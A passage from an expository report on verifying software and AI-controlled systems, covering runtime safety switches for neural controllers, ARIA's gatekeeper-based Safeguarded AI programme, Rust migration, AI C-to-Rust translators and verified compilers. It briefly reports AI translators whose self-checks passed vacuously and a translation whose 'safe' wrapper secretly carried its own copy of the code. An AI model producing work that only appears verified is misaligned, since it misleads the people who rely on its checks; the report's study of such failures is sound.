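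Guardrails should work the same way if a neural network replaced the pilot, since its theorem makes almost no assumptions about who gives the commands. Evidence from real networks comes mostly from smaller vehicles. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues flew drones that imitated spacecraft motion. Neural networks chose the movements, and a runtime check enforced limits on position and speed.

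In July 2026 the US Air Force Research Laboratory announced that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a satellite in orbit. The satellite also carried runtime checks, but they ran in "shadow mode" (AFRL, 2026), which means they showed how they would have responded to the network but did not intervene. The flight therefore provides more evidence about the network than about the checks.

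When the US military let AI fly the X-62, it kept the aircraft's older "safety trips", which The Air Current says monitor over 200 limits and date from the late 1990s. The Air Force completed two more X-62 test campaigns in April 2026, according to ExecutiveGov. The campaigns included enhanced rules to stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits its users set, Aerospace Testing International reports.

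### Why the check needs a model of the world

A runtime check on a neural network resembles the casts between typed and untyped code, but it needs more information. If a function should return an integer and returns None, the error is visible in the value itself. The command "accelerate at 2 metres per second per second" is fine on an empty road but fatal 50 metres from a wall. The check therefore needs the state of the world and a prediction of what the command will do to it, and the model that makes the prediction has to be correct.

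Suppose rain halves the braking deceleration of the car above to 2.5 metres per second squared. The car now needs 10 + 80 = 90 metres to stop. The switch still acts at 50 metres, as its proof requires, and the car hits the wall at about 14 metres per second. The theorem is still true, but it only covers a car on a dry road. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that physical failures can also change how a machine moves and so invalidate the design of its switch. Their version of the architecture aims to cope with both software and physical failures.

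When a cast fails in a gradually typed program, the less precisely typed side is to blame. After a crash in a Simplex system, however, blaming the network makes little sense, because the design was supposed to work with any network. The fault must lie in the model, the sensors, the safe controller or another part of the trusted base.

The algorithm by Alshiekh and colleagues guarantees safety only while the model holds. If the tank does something the model rules out, such as filling by 5 litres in a second, the algorithm counts the game as won and no longer requires the shield to keep the tank safe. Engineers can reduce the risk by making the model pessimistic, for example by assuming every road is wet, but the car will then brake more often than it needs to. They can also monitor the model and raise an alarm when the world departs from it, although the alarm may come too late to help.

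### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to apply the same structure to much more powerful AI systems. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that mathematical proof is the only path to AI that people can control. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
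- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The water tank has all three: the flow rates, the rule about overflowing, and the algorithm that solves the game. The proposals extend them to far larger problems, such as building a machine for making DNA that provably can't produce certain pathogens. If a risk can't be eliminated, the proof would show that its probability stays below a set bound.

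Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, objects that proofs apply to symbols, not the physical world. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This showed that bugs in the code would not make the software fail, but it did not guarantee a successful landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only around 20% of the total risk in one analysis.

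He also doubts that anyone can build the models. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has around 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs data about its starting point. Researchers at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the map took 1.4 petabytes to store. Even a perfect proof about a DNA machine would not show that the machine a buyer receives matches the one in the proof.

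The example of the simulated body is weaker than it looks, because a DNA machine could run a much narrower check, such as whether a sequence matches a list of known pathogens. This check only compares text, so a proof about it doesn't need to model cells. But the proof wouldn't cover new pathogens, which are a large part of what people fear from advanced AI.

Dickson also claims that no physical system in use has a proof of the kind these proposals describe. The strongest counterexample is ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a formal verification of part of ACAS X in 2015. But their proof assumes that the aircraft respond correctly to the system's advice and have no mechanical faults, which supports Dickson's point about what proofs leave out.

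Omohundro replied that engineers can design new systems to be provably safe, so nobody has to verify arbitrary ones. He pointed out that physicists know the laws governing everyday matter, and that each branch of engineering has formal models and rules for safe design. He also expected AI to make proofs easy to produce, citing forecasts that it would prove theorems as well as a person with a PhD by 2026.

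The forecast about proofs has held up well, as the AI-written proofs about Signal show. The argument from physics is less convincing, because making proofs easier to produce doesn't make the physical models more accurate. Engineers simplify the laws of motion differently for each purpose, and each simplification leaves something out. Singletary and colleagues, for example, treated an aircraft as a single point.

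The specification can be as hard to write as the model. Proving that a program performs only certain actions is feasible, but a proof that it harms nothing else on the internet would have to describe every other system it might reach, including their undiscovered bugs.

Designing systems for proof also doesn't help with those already built without it. Omohundro accepted that the transition could be very hard because these older systems would remain exposed. A Simplex switch works on an existing network, but only where people can specify and predict the danger, as they can with a wall or an altitude limit.

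### What ARIA is building

The largest attempt to put the framework into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees. A "gatekeeper" would let the AI act only through a verified process.

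The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why he had stopped a competition to develop specialised machine learning for it. General AI models had improved so quickly that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway. Nora Ammann, who has replaced him as director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, that the £18 million for that work went to its mathematical tools instead. She adds that an international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely.

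ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and moved its main focus to cybersecurity, as ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains. Projects from the first round could continue to their planned end. The team on one project interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

ARIA's reasons for the change are speed and urgency. It hasn't conceded Dickson's argument, but the new focus avoids his main objection. A proof about a firewall requires a model of a processor and a network protocol, which people designed and can describe exactly, while a proof about a power grid requires a model of weather and demand. Ammann's plan keeps physical systems as a later goal, including a Simplex architecture with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup.

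The programme is due to end in late 2027. At the start of December 2026, ARIA had not announced the winners of its first cybersecurity call but was already accepting further proposals. Teams will build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will try to break each system.

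## Moving existing code to memory safety

Memory safety concerns only how a program uses its own memory, so guaranteeing it doesn't require a model of the program's surroundings, such as roads or weather. Companies have added it to large existing systems, mostly by writing new parts in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects most code that could cause a memory error.

Dan Wallach runs a DARPA programme for translating C into Rust. In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Wallach (2026) gives a small example of the errors he wants to remove. A C program copies the password a user types into an 8-byte buffer, compares it with the right password, and sets a flag if they match. The copying function doesn't check the length, so a long wrong password can run past the buffer and overwrite the flag, and the program then lets the intruder in. Even the right password is a byte too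 long, because it has eight characters and C adds a zero byte to mark the end.

### Ownership and borrowing

Besides running past the end of a buffer, a program can use memory after freeing it, or free it twice. Rust prevents these errors with a few rules:

- Every value has one owner, usually a variable. When the owner goes out of scope, the program frees the memory. Assigning the value to another variable moves ownership, and the compiler rejects any later use of the old variable.
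- Other code can borrow the value through a reference, but the reference may not outlive the value.
- At any moment a value may have many references that can only read it, or one that can write to it, but not both.

A music player might keep a list of song numbers:

```
let mut songs = vec![12, 7, 30];
let first = &songs[0];
songs.push(45);
println!("{}", first);
```

The second line borrows the first song, and the third adds a song to the list. If the list has no spare room, the program moves it to a larger block of memory and frees the old one, which leaves `first` pointing at freed memory. The equivalent C++ program compiles, but Rust's compiler rejects the third line because adding a song requires writing to the list while `first` is still in use.

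The compiler can't always determine whether a position is inside a list, particularly if the position comes from a user. In those cases Rust checks the position at run time and panics (stops with an error) if it is out of range.

These rules also exclude some correct programs. In a doubly linked list, for example, both of an item's neighbours point to it, so it has no obvious single owner.

### Unsafe code behind a safe interface

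Programmers can bypass some of Rust's rules by marking a block of code `unsafe`. Inside the block they can follow raw pointers like those in C, call C functions and do a few other things that the compiler can't check. The compiler's other checks still apply.

Rust's standard library uses an unsafe block in `split_at_mut`, which divides a list into two parts that a program can write to separately. The compiler can't verify that the parts don't overlap. The function first checks that the dividing position isn't past the end of the list, then creates the two references in unsafe code. Its callers don't need unsafe code themselves, and no position they pass can cause a memory error.

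Jung, Jourdan and colleagues (2018), in *RustBelt*, proved that this way of enclosing unsafe code works. An ordinary proof about a type system shows that code obeying its rules is safe, which is no help with code that breaks them. Jung and colleagues instead defined each type by what its holder may do with memory. Holding a writable reference to an integer, for example, means having sole access to a place in memory that contains an integer until the borrowing ends. The proof then has two parts:

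1. If the compiler accepts a function with no unsafe code, the function respects the meanings of the types in its signature (its list of argument and result types).
2. For a library with unsafe code, the researchers derive a condition that somebody has to prove separately.

Jung and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof that a whole program is memory-safe if every unsafe library in it meets its condition. They also proved that some of the most important libraries meet theirs. While working on the proof for a lock, Jung discovered that the standard library let threads share data they should not have shared.

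The theorem covers a simplified core of Rust but not the compiler. Unverified unsafe libraries remain in the trusted base. Adding the line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` makes the compiler reject unsafe blocks throughout a package, but Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* notes that the guarantee requires the package's dependencies to avoid them too.

### Evidence from Android

Android's developers began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019, when memory errors caused 76% of the system's vulnerabilities. The share had fallen to 24% by 2024 (Google, 2024), and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it fell below 20% in 2025. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not shrink just because other bugs became more common.

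By November 2025 Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one memory-safety vulnerability. That is about 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in Android's C and C++. One vulnerability is too few to give a reliable rate, and people have had longer to find bugs in the C and C++. But even if the true rate for Rust were five times as high, it would be about a thousandth of the C and C++ rate.

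About 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as dangerous as C, they would contain around 200 vulnerabilities. Google found only one, a buffer overflow in the image library CrabbyAVIF, and fixed it before release. Android's memory allocator would also have stopped an attacker from exploiting the bug, because the allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with inaccessible pages.

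Vander Stoep adds that developers undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and that Rust changes spend 25% less time in review. The languages were not assigned at random, so some of the difference may be because the Rust projects were easier. But Google compared changes of similar size, and many engineers write both languages.

### Whether old bugs decay

In 2024 most of Android's code was still in languages without memory safety. Google's explanation for the improvement is that vulnerabilities have a limited lifetime. If the average lifetime is L years, the share still present after t years is

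e^(−t/L)

For Android, the average lifetime L of a vulnerability is about 2.5 years. After five years, e^(−5/2.5), or 13.5%, of the vulnerabilities remain, a 7.4-fold reduction. A wider study of open-source software gives a 3.4-fold reduction over the same period, which corresponds to an average lifetime of about four years.

Google also simulated a code base that doubles every six years while its developers take ten years to switch to a safe language for new code. The number of vulnerabilities fell even though the amount of unsafe code kept growing, because a larger share of that code was old. Google concludes that developers don't need to rewrite existing code.

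However, L measures how quickly people find and fix bugs, and the data include only the bugs that somebody found. AI tools are now finding more of the rest. Google (2024) reported that fuzz tests written with AI had exposed a vulnerability in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Claude's work on no-crash proofs later exposed hundreds of other bugs that fuzzing had missed. Old code evidently had more bugs left than the data suggested.

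Suppose AI makes discovery four times faster, so L falls from 2.5 years to about seven and a half months. After a year, 20% of the vulnerabilities would remain instead of 67%. If the developers find them first, the old code becomes safe sooner, though they must fix about 2.4 times as many in that year. But attackers can run the same tools, and a bug they find is dangerous on every device that hasn't received the fix. The case for leaving old code alone is therefore reasonable for a well-staffed project that can deliver updates quickly, but much weaker for an abandoned library inside a router.

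AI-assisted searches for vulnerabilities will also put the low count for Rust to a harder test. *rust-in-peace* (Sergei G, 2026) describes one such search, which covers popular Rust libraries and the Rust parts of Chromium, the browser Chrome is based on.

Developers who can't rewrite everything can start with parsers, which read untrusted data. Wallach suggests that hand-written parsers arguably cause 80% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++. Chromium's developers have replaced its parsers for PNG images, JSON and web fonts with Rust ones. Google's security team also used AI to translate giflib, a C image library, into Rust. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the Rust version is as fast as the original but that the translation needed human oversight.

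### Translating C automatically

Rewriting by hand is expensive. Wallach cites an industry estimate of a trillion dollars for a billion lines, or 1,000 dollars a line.

C2Rust, from the companies Immunant and Galois, translates C into Rust using fixed rules and keeps the code's low-level structure. When Wallach gave it a three-line program that greets the user by name, it produced more than 30 lines of Rust that still called C's printing function and crashed if the user gave no name. The main function is marked unsafe, so the compiler can't check its pointers.

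The unsafe code is hard to remove because a C pointer doesn't record how long its buffer is or which part of the program should free it. A translator has to infer both from the rest of the program, and may have to redesign the data structures. Language models are much better at this than fixed rules. *ORBIT* (2026), which presents a system of AI agents, compares three translators on 24 C programs, most between 1,000 and 4,000 lines long.

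| Translator | Output compiles | Output passes the tests | Average share of unsafe lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2Rust | 15 of 24 | 5 of 24 | 69.6% |
| CRUST-Bench's repair loop, with a language model | 11 of 24 | 6 of 24 | 0.68% |
| ORBIT, with interfaces it generated itself | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 0.11% |

The averages cover only programs that compiled, so they describe different sets of programs.

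Small differences between C and Rust still cause mistakes. ORBIT replaced C's `pow` with a Rust function that calculates with 32-bit numbers, while C converts to 64 bits first. It also replaced `fputs`, which stops at the first zero byte, with a function that writes everything.

Translating C into idiomatic Rust, the kind an experienced Rust programmer would write, is harder than translating it into Rust that works. On part of the same benchmark, *SACTOR* (2026) reports 85% success for translations that keep the style of C and 52% for idiomatic ones.

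DARPA's TRACTOR programme started in June 2025 with six teams. DARPA wants automatic translations as good as a skilled Rust developer's. On the first set of test programs, the teams passed 82.2% on average, with results ranging from 48.0% to 98.7%, according to figures quoted in *ORBIT*.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory runs the TRACTOR tests of C-to-Rust translators. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) explains that a translated library needs some unsafe code if existing C programs are to call it. The usual solution is a thin unsafe wrapper that converts the arguments and calls a safe function. In one team's translation, the wrapper contained its own complete copy of the function and never called the safe one. Someone who only checked that a safe version existed would have missed the copy.

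The evaluators also had to decide what a translation should do when the C has undefined behaviour, for example when a long password overruns its buffer. Any result is then a valid refinement of the C. In principle, Okhravi and colleagues expect the translation to match the compiled C program's behaviour, but their automatic scoring skips tests known to involve undefined behaviour. They consider a silent change in behaviour the worst outcome, and say the best way to handle such cases is unclear.

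### Tests the translators had not seen

The Rust compiler can check a translation for memory safety whether a person or a program wrote it, but it can't check whether the translation behaves the same as the original C code. Translators usually rely on tests for that.

*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such tests can mislead. Its system, Reboot, translated six interpreters of 6,000 to 23,000 lines, including the JavaScript interpreter mujs. AI agents first removed features from the C program until it could do little more than print a message. They translated that version and then restored the features one at a time, testing the whole program after each step.

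Every translation passed all the tests the agents had worked with, but pass rates on tests the agents had never seen were between 62% and 92%. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours, cost $460 to $1,780, and needed up to 11 short interventions by a person. The cost was at most 30 cents a line, excluding the work of finding and fixing the remaining errors. When the researchers put 20 historical vulnerabilities back into mujs and translated it, the translation eliminated the memory errors among them.

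*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) tested translations that other researchers had published. For 11 of 34 AI translators, both the C and the Rust were available in runnable form. The study ran each C program and its Rust translation on the same inputs, ignoring differences that arose only where the C had undefined behaviour. It found faulty translations from all 11 translators, with 160 defects in total, 93 of which caused wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs.

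One C function computes n(2n − 1), but its Rust translation sums a series that equals n². The two agree when n is 0 or 1, but when n is 3, the C returns 15 and the Rust returns 9. According to the translator's records, this function passed both a fuzzer and a model checker. As configured, the model checker never reached the comparison between the two programs, so its pass was vacuous, like some theorems that AI translators write in Lean.

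The translators' own checks had accepted 86 faulty translations. In 81 cases, the check had never compared the original and translated programs on an input that would reveal the fault. Several of the translators date from 2024 and used weaker models than today's, so the defect count is poor evidence about current ones. The problem with the checks is more lasting, since only one of the 34 papers reports testing its check on translations known to be wrong. Hassnain tested his own check by planting bugs, and it caught between 20% and 91% of them depending on the translator, so he probably missed some defects too.

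A translation also goes out of date as the original code changes. *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (Stenberg, 2026) discusses two AI rewrites of curl, the file-transfer program Stenberg leads. In one, which its developers say cost $8,600, AI agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in about three weeks. During that time, curl's developers fixed more than 200 bugs in the original. The Rust version's maintainers have to copy those fixes or do without them.

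### Keeping the C and adding checks

A compiler or processor can also add memory safety to C without a translation.

CCured, which George Necula and colleagues presented in 2002, analyses a C program and sorts its pointers by how the program uses them. If the program only follows a pointer, CCured adds a test that it isn't null. If the program uses it to step through an array, the pointer carries the array's limits, and the program tests every access against them. Pointers that the program converts between unrelated types need slower checks. A garbage collector, which frees memory only when nothing refers to it, prevents the program from using memory that has been freed.

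Fil-C, a recent compiler by Filip Pizlo, keeps a hidden record of the memory each pointer may use and checks every access against it. It compiles many existing programs with few or no changes.

With Apple's extension to the Clang compiler, a programmer annotates a pointer with the number of items it refers to, and the compiler adds checks to enforce that limit. Programmers can adopt the extension one file at a time, much as they add types to a Python program, but it doesn't prevent a program from using memory that has been freed.

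CHERI, from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, moves memory-safety checks into the processor. Each pointer becomes a capability, which contains the bounds of the memory it may access and a hidden tag. Overwriting a capability with ordinary data clears the tag, so a program can't forge a capability. Researchers adapted about six million lines of desktop software by changing roughly 0.026% of them.

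| Method | What it requires | Approximate slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| CCured | Recompiling, with some changes to the source | 0% to 150% |
| Fil-C | Recompiling, with few changes | 50% to 300% |
| Apple's annotations | Annotations on pointers | 5% on average, near 30% at worst |
| CHERI | A new processor, and few changes to the source | 15% on an Arm prototype |
| Translation by Reboot | A new program | 28% to 51% for most of the interpreters |

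The designers of CHERI expect a processor built for speed to reduce its slowdown to a few per cent. Wallach objects that hardware protection does nothing for the computers people already own. He also mentions memory tagging, which Apple ships in the iPhone 17. It gives each block of memory and each pointer a 4-bit tag and stops the program if the two tags differ. Because only 16 tags are possible, a stray pointer's tag can match by chance.

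Adding checks avoids the errors that translation introduces. Fil-C looks like a better choice than a rewrite for an old program that few people still develop and that doesn't need to be fast. But when one of these checks catches an error, the program still stops, whereas Rust's compiler reports many errors before the program runs.

### What memory safety lets through

In October 2025 Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, replaced its basic command-line tools with versions written in Rust. The new `date` command accepted an option to show when a file had last changed, but ignored it and gave the current time. A script that looked for software updates relied on this option, so some computers stopped checking automatically. Similarly, one of the AI translations that Hassnain tested prints the last three lines of a file when asked for the last three bytes.

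Unsafe code can still cause memory errors. The first officially numbered vulnerability in Linux's Rust code was published in December 2025. It was in Binder, the Android driver for which Runtime Verification later proved that one part never panics. One thread moved a list's items to a temporary list and released its lock, but another thread could still remove an item in an unsafe block. Both threads could then change the same pointers at once and crash the system. The code included a comment on why the removal was supposed to be safe, but the explanation didn't cover the temporary list. Anyone proving the condition that RustBelt requires would have had to deal with this case.

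A panic can also be very damaging. On 18 November 2025, a database change at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the web, doubled the size of a file used to detect bots, pushing it over a limit in a Rust program. The program called `unwrap`, which returns an operation's result if it succeeded and panics if it failed, so it panicked, and many websites were unavailable for hours. Wallach compares the mistake to following a null pointer in C. Rust worked as designed, since a panic is memory-safe. Ruling out such failures would take a proof that the program never panics.

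Memory errors may also account for only a small share of a program's vulnerabilities. Stenberg judges that a language like Rust would probably have prevented 14 (17%) of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl's developers confirmed in 2026 up to mid-November. The usual figure for large C and C++ programs is about 70%. Decades of testing may have left curl with unusually few memory errors. These percentages also don't reflect severity, and Google finds that memory errors tend to be more severe than other vulnerabilities.

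### One property for every program

Programmers can move a program to Rust without first recovering its specification, because memory safety means the same thing for an image decoder as for a music player. The compiler checks ownership and borrowing one function at a time, using only the signatures of the other functions that function calls, so the checking grows roughly in proportion to the amount of code. Is there a property that applies to every neural network and that a tool can check one layer at a time?

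Memory safety helps little here, because a neural network performs a fixed series of operations on arrays of known size. Local robustness applies to any classifier, but a verifier usually has to analyze all the layers together to prove it.

A closer match is a limit on how much each layer can magnify a change in its input. If one layer at most doubles a change and the next at most triples it, together they magnify it at most six times. A tool can calculate each layer's limit separately and multiply the results.

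The trouble is that the product can be far too high. Consider again the network that limits a number to the range from 0 to 1:

r = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

If x changes by d, each of the two units changes by at most d. A tool that analyzes the subtraction alone has to allow for one unit rising by d while the other falls by d, so it limits the change in r to 2d. The units never move in opposite directions, so r actually changes by at most d. With ten copies of this network in a row, the layer-by-layer limit is 2^10 = 1,024 times the change in x, while the true limit is still 1 times that change.

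Developers can keep the product small by training every layer not to magnify changes, but like other certified training, this tends to make the network less accurate. Like local robustness, such a limit also doesn't ensure that the output is correct.

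## Replacing one software component with a verified one

A Rust rewrite can rule out memory errors and still give wrong answers, as Ubuntu's `date` command did. Engineers who need the right answers can replace a component with one that comes with a proof of what it computes, while leaving the rest of the system alone. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the interface by listing the calls that other code makes to the component and the data that passes each way.
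2. Write a specification, taken from a published standard or recovered from the old component.
3. Build the replacement and prove that it meets the specification.
4. Run both components on real traffic, act only on the old one's answers, and investigate every disagreement.
5. Switch to the new component, and keep the old one running for a while as a check.

Step 4 is necessary because the proof shows only that the new code meets the specification. Nobody has proved that the specification matches the old component's behavior.

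### Amazon's authorization engine

Amazon Web Services followed this procedure for the engine that decides whether to allow a customer's request. Together, more than 200 services call it over a billion times a second. Customers write policies that allow or deny actions, and one matching "deny" overrides any number of "allows".

The old engine was written in Java. After about a decade, its engineers found it increasingly hard to be sure that a change wouldn't alter some customer's results (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, 2025, *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*). They considered proving the Java code correct, but the available tools struggled with its exceptions and changing data structures, so they decided to write a new engine in Dafny and worked out its specification from the old code and documentation.

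The specification is itself a program, written for clarity rather than speed. One part decides whether a text matches a pattern such as `photo-*.jpg`, where the star stands for any run of characters. When it reaches a star, it tries both ending the run there and matching one more character. This rule is easy to check, but following it can take exponential time. The production version takes quadratic time at worst, and a proof shows that the two versions agree on every pattern and text. About half of the production version's 220 lines exist only for the proof.

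Because the specification could run, the engineers tested it against the old engine early on. Purely random requests were of little use because the engine denies nearly all of them immediately, so they wrote generators that produced policies and requests likely to match. They found 13 differences and corrected the specification. They also proved 52 general statements about it, including the rule about denials.

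The new engine had to be in Java, and the people who ran the old one wanted to be able to read the code. Dafny's own compiler produces slow, cluttered Java, so the team wrote another compiler whose output follows the Dafny code almost line by line. Nobody has proved this compiler correct, so it belongs to the trusted base. Tests with randomly generated programs exposed several bugs in it.

During 2023 the new engine ran as a "shadow", processing real requests while customers received the old engine's answers. Amazon began with 0.1% of requests and worked up to all of them. Comparing the two engines' answers revealed seven mismatches, all caused by the specification and none by the proofs or tools. In one case, the engineers had simplified the specification by dropping milliseconds from dates and times. If a policy allowed access before 12:00:00.500 and a request arrived at 12:00:00.200, an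 engine that ignored milliseconds would treat the times as equal and deny the request.

The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10^15 requests. At a billion requests a second, that is less than 12 days of traffic, so the test could have missed a difference that affects one request in 10^15. Amazon switched engines in early 2024 and ran the old one as the shadow for another month. It found no differences and turned the old engine off.

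The new engine makes decisions three times as fast, with response times 65% lower on average. A careful rewrite without proofs might have achieved much of this, but the proofs let the engineers optimize aggressively, and they never saw an optimization change a result.

The work took four years, divided equally between the verified code, the compiler and testing. At one stage, most changes to the code or tools broke at least one proof, which could delay a release by up to 14 days. The engineers made the proofs more stable by hiding definitions from the automatic solver except where a proof depended on them. In the module that handles text, this lengthened the proofs from 300 lines to 1,100.

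### Why refinements compose

Amazon's engineers argued in stages, from the specification to the Dafny code and from there to the Java. To see why refinements chain together like this, consider the set of all behaviours a component can have, where a behaviour is one complete sequence of inputs and outputs. B refines A if every behaviour of B is also a behaviour of A. If C refines B as well, then

behaviours of C ⊆ behaviours of B ⊆ behaviours of A

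where ⊆ means "is contained in", so C refines A.

Properties proved about A also hold for C, because C can't do anything that A couldn't. For example, if A never sets a music player's volume above 100, neither does C. Proofs about the whole player also remain valid, as long as they relied only on A's specification and the other parts communicate with the component only through its interface.

The set has to include running forever as a behaviour. Otherwise, a component that never returned an answer would refine everything.

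Users may still notice a valid refinement, as they did when the new memcpy broke the sound in Adobe's Flash player.

### Secrecy and timing

A replacement component can refine the specification and still lose a property the old component had, such as confidentiality. Suppose a help desk gives each customer a ticket number, and the specification allows any six-digit number. The old component picks one at random. A replacement that uses the customer's six-digit PIN refines the specification, since every PIN is a permitted number, but it prints a secret on every ticket.

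The argument about sets fails here because secrecy isn't a property of a single behaviour. No single ticket breaks the rule, and the leak only shows when someone compares the tickets of customers with different PINs. Randomness has the same problem, since a key generator that always returns the same key refines "return any 128-bit key". One remedy is to remove such choices from the specification. The seL4 researchers ruled out any that a program could observe, so that their confidentiality theorem would carry over to the C code.

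A refinement can also introduce a timing leak, because most specifications don't cover timing. A function that checks a password might compare every character, while its replacement stops at the first wrong one. An attacker who measures the response times can then work out the password one character at a time. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) uses a similar leak in an encryption library as an example of a fault that tests and code review can both miss. Proving that there is no such leak requires a semantics that includes timing, or at least the sequence of branches and memory accesses, in the program's behaviour.

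### A verified compiler

A compiler is a natural candidate for a verified replacement because its specification is short: the compiled program should refine the source program. CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C, has a machine-checked proof of this. Leroy (2009), in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, states the theorem for a source program S, a compiled program C and a behaviour B:

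if CompCert compiles S to C, and S has behaviour B, and B is not "going wrong", then C has behaviour B

"Going wrong" means performing an undefined operation, such as reading outside an array. CompCert's version of C is deterministic, so the source program S has only one behaviour for given inputs. Anything people prove about that behaviour in the source therefore also holds for the compiled code, which removes most of the compiler from the trusted base.

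CompCert translates a program in 14 passes through 8 intermediate languages. Leroy proved each pass correct separately, and because refinements compose, these proofs together prove the whole sequence correct.

If the source program can go wrong, CompCert's theorem allows the compiled program to do anything. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so only testing can show that CompCert is useful. The theorem covers a program's input and output and whether it finishes, goes wrong or runs forever. It doesn't cover timing, so CompCert could in principle turn code that always takes the same time into code that leaks a key. In 2009 the proof also left out the parser, assembler and linker.

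*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) provided an independent test. Its tool, Csmith, writes random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers and compares the results. If one compiler's result differs from the others, that compiler is probably wrong. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, and most of the work went into generating programs whose results depend on none of them.

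"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to reports of more than 325 bugs. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC that came with Ubuntu compiled a function so that it evaluated 1 > 255 as true.

Yang and colleagues found wrong-code bugs in CompCert too, but only in its unproved parts. They found none in its verified middle stage, although they found bugs in the middle stage of every other compiler they tested. CompCert performs only light optimization, so less could go wrong, but the result is still some of the best evidence that verification works in practice.

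### Checking each translation

Few developers want to give up GCC or LLVM for a compiler that optimizes less. Translation validation lets them keep the one they have. A validator compares the source with the compiled code after each compilation and tries to prove that one refines the other:

```
compile S to C
if the validator accepts S and C, return C
otherwise, report an error
```

Leroy points out that an unverified compiler paired with a validator that has been proved correct gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler, however many bugs the unverified compiler has. The method saves work when the validator is much simpler than the compiler. Whether a translation is correct is undecidable in general, so any validator will reject some correct translations.

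*Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to the part of LLVM that generates instructions for 64-bit ARM processors. This code generator produces the machine code for the operating systems of about five billion phones and other devices. LLVM's code generators together have about a million lines of C++. The idea came from a conversation with a carmaker's software architect, who wanted to use the newest LLVM. Makers of safety-critical products normally keep one compiler version for a product's whole life because they already know its faults.

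The validator, arm-tv, takes one function at a time:

1. It has LLVM translate the function from LLVM's intermediate language into ARM instructions.
2. It translates those instructions back into the intermediate language.
3. It simplifies the result with LLVM's own optimizer.
4. It uses a solver-based tool called Alive2 to check that the result refines the original function.

If the last check fails, at least one of the first three steps contains a mistake. The researchers found 45 new bugs in LLVM this way, and its developers have fixed most of them.

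One bug was in how LLVM compiled an operation that replaces a single byte in a block of 16. The compiled instruction wrote the byte at the block's address plus the given position, which is correct for positions 0 to 15. For position 40, LLVM's rules allow the new block to have meaningless contents, but the compiled code overwrote unrelated memory. LLVM now uses the remainder after dividing the position by 16, so position 40 becomes position 8. The block's contents are still meaningless, but this is a valid refinement and leaves other memory unchanged.

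A test would expose this bug only if it used a bad position and somebody noticed the corrupted memory. However, arm-tv is itself unverified. Its second step relies on 14,400 lines of C++, and Alive2 follows loops for only a limited number of passes. A bug found by arm-tv is therefore stronger evidence than a clean result.

### Cryptographic libraries

Verified replacements have spread furthest in cryptography. According to Chakarov and colleagues, the most noteworthy deployments are perhaps those in Firefox and the Linux kernel of EverCrypt, a collection that includes HACL*. Python's developers have also replaced the built-in versions of its hash functions with HACL* code. Google's Chrome uses arithmetic routines from Fiat-Crypto, a tool that generates code for a chosen prime number together with a proof in Rocq. Linux also contains Fiat-Crypto code.

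Cryptographic code suits this method unusually well. A published standard states exactly what each function must compute and usually includes sample inputs and outputs. The functions are short, and most take in bytes and return bytes without reading or changing any other state, so a new version can replace the old one while keeping the same interface. One proof also benefits everyone who uses the algorithm.

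Tests are weak here, too. Much cryptographic code calculates remainders after division by a large prime, and uses shortcuts to avoid dividing. The same trick works for the small prime 97. Since 100 leaves remainder 3, the code can multiply everything above the last two digits by 3 and add it back:

4,567 → 45 × 3 + 67 = 202 → 2 × 3 + 2 = 8

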